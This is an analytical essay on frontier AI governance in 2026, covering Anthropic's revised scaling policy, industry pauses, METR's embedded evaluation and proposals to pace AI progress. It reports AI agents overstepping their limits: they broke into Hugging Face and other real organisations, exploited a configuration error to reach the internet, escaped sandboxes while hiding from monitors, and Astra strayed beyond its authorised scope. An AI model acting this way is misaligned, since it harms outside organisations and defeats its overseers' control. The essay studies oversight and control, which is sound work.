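In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from autumn 2024 in which the heads of rival companies describe the future AI could bring. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long and predicts enormous prosperity. In the much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Barkett read both closely for what they include and leave out, using the concept of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a publicly shared vision of a desirable future that technology would make possible. Scholars developed the concept mainly to study governments.

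He finds the same four moves in both essays. Each author distances himself from hype, then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts the end of most diseases. Each presents AGI as the next step in human history, which obscures the investment decisions behind it. Altman sums up decades of competing research in the phrase "deep learning worked". Each admits to risks but keeps his optimistic conclusion. And each describes a future that people could hardly reach without companies like his, while saying little about competitors, revenue or investors.

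Barkett's main finding is that the two essays are similar. He would expect the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic to tell different stories, since the companies compete and have different views of risk. He thinks their shared position pushes both leaders towards the same story because that story makes a private company's authority look like service to the public. He also points out that people in poor countries appear in both essays mainly as beneficiaries, with no part in deciding what to build.

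This last observation is hard to dispute, and it applies to Microsoft and Meta too. Barkett's claim about a common cause is weaker because it rests on only two texts, both written by American chief executives for a general audience within weeks of each other. He acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance, and that he has no contrasting company to test his theory against. He also did not study readers, so he cannot say whether the essays persuaded anyone.

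Barkett's first move is also difficult to refute. If Amodei had not warned against grandiosity, he would have looked grandiose, and since he did, Barkett reads the warning as a way to gain authority. Barkett does offer a test: whether an author's caveats narrow the claims that follow. By this test, Amodei deserves more credit than Barkett gives him. Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the time experiments take, and uses them to explain why progress might be ten times faster rather than a thousand times. Barkett thinks these numbers only look calculated. They are speculative, but an estimate with stated limits is easier to challenge than a promise of boundless progress.

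Suleyman's essay came a year later and was not part of the study, but it is a reasonable further case. It makes three of the four moves. He rejects the race to AGI but announces that he will build superintelligence, calls AI "the next phase" of a long human journey, and admits that nobody knows how to contain such systems but carries on. The fourth move is missing, because he names Microsoft throughout and openly advertises for staff. The essay supports Barkett's suggestion that the pattern extends beyond two companies, but it also shows that a company can present itself as a commercial actor and still claim to serve humanity.

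Barkett wants public forums where AI companies must argue as commercial interests, on the same terms as everyone else, rather than as humanity's representatives. He does not say who would run them. For three weeks, the Musk trial came close to being such a forum. Gold and Delouya report that it made public hundreds of pages of private emails and messages, Brockman's diaries, and OpenAI's early fundraising ideas, including a cryptocurrency.

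## February to October 2026: a promise to pause withdrawn, then actual pauses

While OpenAI was preparing for the Musk trial, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This had been the firmest promise of restraint from any frontier developer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) on 24 February. The company now writes that it cannot commit on its own to the measures it believes the whole industry needs.

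Within about six months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work anyway, largely because AI models had broken into other organisations' computers.

### When Anthropic would still wait

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it will do regardless of its competitors and another of what every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The first list is fairly modest. Anthropic will maintain the ASL-3 filters and security it already had. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model has moved to the second list.

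In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals were careless. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. For now, it defines this as a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

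In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic does not define "significant", and any delay shrinks its lead. If it is six months ahead, stops completely, and regards a lead of less than two months as insignificant, the promise expires after four months, even if the safeguards need a year. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a fully informed leader also takes precautions in proportion to its lead, so Anthropic has promised roughly what the race model predicts a company would do anyway.

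In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their safeguards before going further. This obligation does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot show this.

Neither promise would cover the hypothetical model that broke into a water utility, because the rival expects to release a comparable model within four weeks, and a model can be good at breaking into networks without being able to double the speed of AI progress. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

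In April, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it can pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, which it could already do without the policy.

### Roadmaps and risk reports

In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists nonbinding public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress and says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it failed to reach it. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. By 2 April, Anthropic had achieved two goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching research projects is much easier than getting results from them, and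 Anthropic then replaced the research goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model it offers to the public, plus any internal model that poses significant extra risk, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic relies on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report. This improves on the 2025 competitor clause because the executives can no longer decide alone.

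Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers see a nearly complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their findings. But Anthropic and its Trust decide whether a report meets the two conditions for review. Williams and Freund say that in the meantime Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". At the end of April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which partly answers this criticism.

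### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company admits this has not happened yet.

Holden Karnofsky, who had introduced the term "transformative AI" as a funder, led the rewrite and defended it more frankly. The old promise had placed little burden on Anthropic until then. Writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with much the same effect.

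He doubts that such a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop, because the evidence was in what he calls the "grey zone". Anthropic had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its model was safe. Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still lacked convincing evidence that the model was dangerous. He thinks a company that paused in those circumstances would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm, and that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat its pause as an opportunity.

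Karnofsky argues that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its lower threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that this was increasingly difficult to establish and depended on rather subjective assessments. If the model had crossed that threshold, which the rewrite removed, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment.

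This supports Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but not necessarily his remedy. Any threshold with serious consequences gives a company a reason to deny having crossed it. Anthropic removed most of the consequences, but it could instead have let someone outside the company decide whether it had crossed a threshold.

### A broken promise or an honest one

Some of the angriest replies to Karnofsky were comments on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said the change broke a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions. A third complained that nobody was discussing the financial interests involved; Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

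Karnofsky replied that he had always written about escape clauses and had expected the policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. He was also surprised by how few people could say exactly who had promised them what. He is right that the 2025 version had a competitor clause, but he conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the promise was binding. Anthropic benefited from that impression for more than two years, including in hiring, so it can't fairly treat the misunderstanding as the public's mistake.

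Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and use the escape clause when the promise became inconvenient, or drop it openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, which Anthropic chose. They worry most that other developers will copy Anthropic in dropping promises without also publishing more about their risks. They also think that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation than it had so far.

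Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the old one, and events that summer tested this prediction.

### Agents outside their tests

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated the attack, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack.

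Other companies had this problem too. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta revealed similar incidents. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

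### What the companies stopped

OpenAI had restricted one model before it discovered its agents' part in the attack. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, explains that the company paused internal access to a model designed to work for long periods because the model had failed in ways the company's tests had missed.

The larger pauses came next. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August pauses to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. Anthropic announced its own pauses on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September,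 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a planned release.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Duration | Threshold or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by 20 July | Failures that its tests had missed | Internal access to a long-running model | Not stated | Not stated | Judgement |
| OpenAI, late July | The attack on Hugging Face | Runs on research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | A limited, more secure way to run code, restored "fairly quickly" | Different for each project | Judgement |
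| OpenAI, August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and tests | Two weeks | Partly a threshold |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | Partly a threshold |
| Anthropic, August | Apparently the summer's incidents | Outside cyber tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Less risky training, by implication | Several weeks | Judgement |
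| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Training of its most capable models, and their internal use | Security tests in which agents tried to escape | 11 days | Judgement |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned public release in October | Not reported | No end date reported | Judgement |

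A published threshold played a part only in August, and its role is hard to isolate. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and on 7 August it decided that Astra might be at that level. But its announcement also cites the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), however, reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI resumed the largest run on 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and began releasing Astra two days later with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. The threshold may have contributed to a delay of a few weeks, which is more than any earlier threshold is known to have done.

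OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the August pause as an example of the company acting on its pledge to slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable. Like Anthropic in its older policies, OpenAI does not say how much risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic paused over a cyber danger that its policy no longer covered, so it had no threshold to apply. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that companies struggle to write the right commitments in advance. It also shows that a company can pause without having promised to. Karnofsky's prediction mostly held too, because the pauses followed specific failures and none lasted the months or years that the old policy might have required.

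OpenAI did write one unusually precise rule that summer. If its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff from three teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they are expected to pause whatever the model was doing. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Because it pauses only a single activity, it is far less disruptive than halting all training.

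### The restart in October

The September pause ended on 1 October, though OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They succeeded, and some reached the internet. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws the agents had found and tightened its network restrictions before ending the pause.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a lower standard than finding no route at all. It may be the best possible, because no test can prove that a system has no undiscovered flaws. But OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had met it.

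The day before the announcement, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, described several vulnerabilities they had found at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks after it happened.

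### The employees' statement

OpenAI had taken the word "pacing" from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of OpenAI and other frontier AI companies published in July. 1,386 people have signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Dario Amodei, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories worry that if AI automates AI research, capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They think each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

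This request for the ability to slow down was much more modest than the six-month pause that the signatories of the 2023 letter demanded, and far easier for people inside the companies to sign. Some of them clearly wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and calling for coordination to slow it down. Sutskever warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

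Several signatories run the companies or research programmes whose pace they want someone to control. Their position is consistent if they believe that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead, as Anthropic had argued in February. But they did not need to wait for a government before designing the tools themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said in his own comment that he would like the companies to start voluntarily. In August, according to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building such tools "across labs and across countries".

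### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he went further than the employees and said companies must actually slow down. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and call it "full" when no human takes part. Amodei thinks this process could move too fast for people to control the results.

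His second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei doesn't show how he reached either number, so both are best treated as informed guesses. He is more persuasive when he argues that every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, given that Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations.

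He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. It does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.
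2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. In October, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI could have told the public about the restart, or checked the repairs that METR and Redwood had not verified. But if evaluators can only check and report, the company still decides whether to stop.

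The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and pledged that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who was still appealing against his court defeat by Altman, posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

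Amodei's essay and the February policy conflict less than they seem to, because in both Anthropic says that it can't usefully slow down alone. In February the company mostly treated the lack of political support for slowing down as a fact to work around, but in September its chief executive tried to build that support. One of the LessWrong commenters had asked for almost exactly this, arguing that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public.

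### The White House accord

The US government responded on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

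None of these three measures limits how quickly a company may improve its models, though they might be useful at companies that have nothing similar. OpenAI's foundation already had a committee with the power to stop a release, and Anthropic had its Trust and its Responsible Scaling Officer, so the accord probably changed little for them. An external auditor may resemble Amodei's embedded evaluator, but one who visits once a year would learn much less than someone who works in the building. The accord is therefore closer to Amodei's first step than to his second, for which he thinks companies would need the government's help. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

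### Objections to pacing

An obvious complaint about Amodei's essay is that it called for slower progress without naming a model that Anthropic would delay or setting a speed limit. A company could accept evaluators, agree that everyone should slow down, and keep to its existing schedule until the others slowed down. His defenders can reply that a speed limit is worthless until someone can check whether companies obey it, which is why the evaluators come first. Companies were also holding back particular models that month, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed work on its own next model in November.

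Others suspect that pacing benefits the companies already in the lead. Amodei himself writes that a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, none of them would lose ground to the others, which is one reason antitrust law could block such an agreement. According to the eWeek article, the new security requirements also make it harder for newcomers to build frontier models.

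Whether the rules would favour incumbents over newcomers depends on details that Amodei and the employees have not settled. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. A small company would pay roughly the same percentage, but would find it much harder to afford the engineers who build secure research environments. A limit that applies only at the frontier would instead help companies behind the leaders, which could continue at full speed and catch up.

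The same catching up worries people who see China as the main rival. Amodei says that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead, and that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. These aims conflict unless China slows down too. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese companies continue as before. After two years, the Americans have made one year's normal progress and gained an extra year for safety work, but they have lost their lead. They lose a month of it for every month they gain. This calculation is too pessimistic if Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Otherwise, Amodei needs his third step to get the time he wants, and he considers some of the steps much harder than others.

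Supporters of speed need not oppose pacing. The writer Venkatesh Rao argues for it on their behalf in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), summing up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's experience offers some support. Its lax security led to a two-week pause in August and another of 11 days in September, and it had to rebuild much of its research environment in a hurry. The company similarly insisted in *Pacing our model development* that the point was not to stop progress.

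But precautions also take time and money. If the models OpenAI monitored used half of its research computing, monitoring that added 20% to their computing would add 10% to the total, or about five weeks of computing a year. That is more than the 25 days of those two pauses, which stopped only part of its work. On these invented but reasonable numbers, monitoring would save time overall only if it prevented something worse than those pauses, such as an accident that led governments to shut down the industry. Rao's slogan is also a poor guide when safety requires a delay that the company will never make up, since someone who wants pacing only because it is faster in the end would have no reason to wait.

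People who think superintelligence could kill everyone consider pacing far too weak, because companies would still be building it, only more slowly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

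Amodei's plan lets development continue while companies improve their safeguards, so someone has to show why it should go slower. The prohibition would bar everyone from proceeding until the conditions are met, as with a new drug. The signatories did not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how a government would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded. Karnofsky, arguing with his critics on LessWrong, said he had seen roughly no political appetite for slowing AI immediately, though that was in the months before the attack on Hugging Face.

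The two proposals also address partly different dangers. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were well short of that. A ban on superintelligence alone would have let OpenAI run the same tests with inadequate security. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the problem, but they would not stop a careful company from eventually building the superintelligence the signatories fear.

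## November 2026: two proposals to limit the pace

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, METR staff were already at Anthropic, measuring how quickly its models were improving. Anthropic had invited them to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its findings on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed a limit on AI progress. Amodei wanted a compulsory wait between model generations, and OpenAI wanted a limit on how intelligent AI becomes compared with people.

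### How fast Anthropic's models were improving

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw data on training and computing power, saw results from unreleased models, and interviewed employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

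Their main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes the finding that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that number very uncertain. If Anthropic's speed doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have worked at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. People still direct the research and mostly use the models as assistants, so the process is some way from full recursive self-improvement. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a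 larger part.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes her coding 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the experiments, she gets through her work only about 1.8 times as fast.

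Anyone judging Anthropic only by its public models would have underestimated the acceleration. The company's safety report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put it at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had kept private, three of which finished training between July and October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at public models could still claim that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic had partly replaced its promise to pause with risk reports. METR compared the published version of the August report with a private one, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

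METR listed several reasons for caution about its estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. But the pace could increase further as AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the work.

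### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Infobae reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He said the details of what drove the speed-up were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That danger is real if a few training methods explain most of the gain. But both reasons justify the same deletions,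 so an outsider can't tell which mattered more. An auditor with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without spreading it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was commenting on her colleagues' report as a reader, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's promises to delay depend on a similar doubling, but Anthropic measures it against an earlier period than METR did, so METR's factor of two does not establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Even if Cotra is right, the promises might not require a delay. One of them applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy, in the following weeks.

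### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November. In it Amodei sketches a law with five principles, which he calls an early outline.

1. Companies assess the risks of the models they sell, and independent auditors check the assessments.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, carry out compulsory tests.
3. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access judge each company's safety practices.
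4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The authorities block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

An AI company could comply with the first three without slowing down, unless a test or an audit found something that led the authorities to act. The last two could slow it directly. They go well beyond the September essay, in which Amodei asked companies to agree on a pace but did not describe a rule.

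thezvi also quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued. AI companies' lobbyists care a great deal about both questions. If compliance did protect companies from lawsuits, a developer that knew of a danger the law had missed would have little financial reason to deal with it.

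thezvi supports most of this but doubts that the reporting and testing rules would have any teeth. A company that disliked them could write an assessment that satisfied the law and revealed very little. He points out that Anthropic already has two documents, a compliance framework written for California's Senate Bill 53 and its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and he takes this as a sign that even a willing company will submit one thing for the law and keep another "for real".

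Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects to the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have power over it. He also thinks the rules would protect incumbents. His worry about officials is most serious for the speed limit, because an agency that can extend a wait as often as it likes can turn it into a ban. But an agency that could never extend the wait would have no time to respond if it found something alarming on the last day. A cap on the total wait, or court review of each extension, would answer much of the complaint.

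Amodei still rejects a full pause, citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on who takes part in a pause, so thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite one if every relevant country and company joined. If he would, his disagreement with people who want a halt is mainly about whether a treaty is possible. If he wouldn't, his position depends on his confidence that AI can be developed safely, and thezvi complains that he asserts this without arguing for it.

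### What a waiting period does

Under the proposed speed limit, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build its successor. People would use the time to study the new model, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary version with a 14-day wait.

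Suppose a developer takes 60 days to build each model and can't start until the previous one is available to help. With no wait, it would build about six models a year. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, or about five models a year, and a 60-day wait would lengthen it to 120 days, or about three.

Real developers, however, can collect data, install chips and test ideas on small models while the newest model is off limits, and they can still use the previous model. Suppose half of the 60 days' work doesn't need the newest model and can be done first. A 14-day wait then ends before the developer needs the newest model, so the cycle stays at 60 days. A 60-day wait leaves the developer idle for 30 days and lengthens the cycle to 90 days.

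| Days from one model to the next | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days of work, all of which needs the last model | 60 | 74 | 120 | 150 |
| 60 days of work, half of which can start without it | 60 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 10 days of work, all of which needs the last model | 10 | 24 | 70 | 100 |

The bottom row is closer to what Amodei fears. If AI did nearly all the research and cut the work to 10 days, a developer without a limit could go through 36 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait it could manage only about five, or six if the work took no time at all. Like a control rod, the wait would therefore slow today's pace modestly but a runaway process drastically.

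The rule does not limit how much better each model is than the last. Five generations a year could still be far too many if each was a large improvement. The wait would help only if people learned something about the model during it and could act on what they learned. A developer could also avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

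The 14-day trial exempts alignment, security and other safety research. Some exemption makes sense, since safety researchers need time with the new model more than anyone. But a tool that finds errors in training code makes a model safer and the next one quicker to build. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research.

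### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic also moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, that the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Tech Trenches and other accounts add that Anthropic postponed the general release of some newer models until it was better at detecting misuse.

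In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei defends the six-week delay as "substantial" because American companies are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, or more than a few months ahead of each other. On those figures, Anthropic gave up between an eighth and a quarter of an American lead over China, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over an American rival. It would lose less if its engineers used the weeks to improve their methods and then trained a better model.

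Most of Anthropic's business went on as before. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and kept selling them. Its existing models could still help with research, since the 14-day rule covers only new ones. Postponing one pretraining run also didn't stop the company from further training models it already had. Competitors kept releasing models too. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

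Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened, when no outsider had seen the original date. The newsletter also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its registration statement of 26 October, the company said it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. Lying in a prospectus is illegal, so this weakens the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay, and the newsletter accepts that something was delayed. But it also means that on 30 November Amodei was mostly announcing a sacrifice that investors had known about when they bought their shares.

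Those investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore shows little about how investors viewed the delay, except that they did not see it as a disaster.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could check some of this. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees now had company computers, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain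 details of how its models are built.

These terms are much better than those for the November report, which allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information it chose. McCandlish described that report as a separate project that began earlier. It is uncertain whether the embedded team could publish what METR had to leave out in November, because the methods behind the speed-up might count as details of how the models are built.

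thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. He calls the original commitment excellent and says the companies are doing good things by letting evaluators in. But they have intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying for them even when they mean well. Anthropic's own description somewhat supports him. A member of a risk assessment team sees a good deal, but not necessarily everything that a researcher who trains the models sees.

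With access to the records of Anthropic's computers, the six evaluators could easily confirm the day on which pretraining began, or whether anyone used a new model in its first 14 days. But to judge whether an experiment was really safety research, they would have to understand it, and six people can't do that for every project. The evaluators also have no power to stop any of the work they check.

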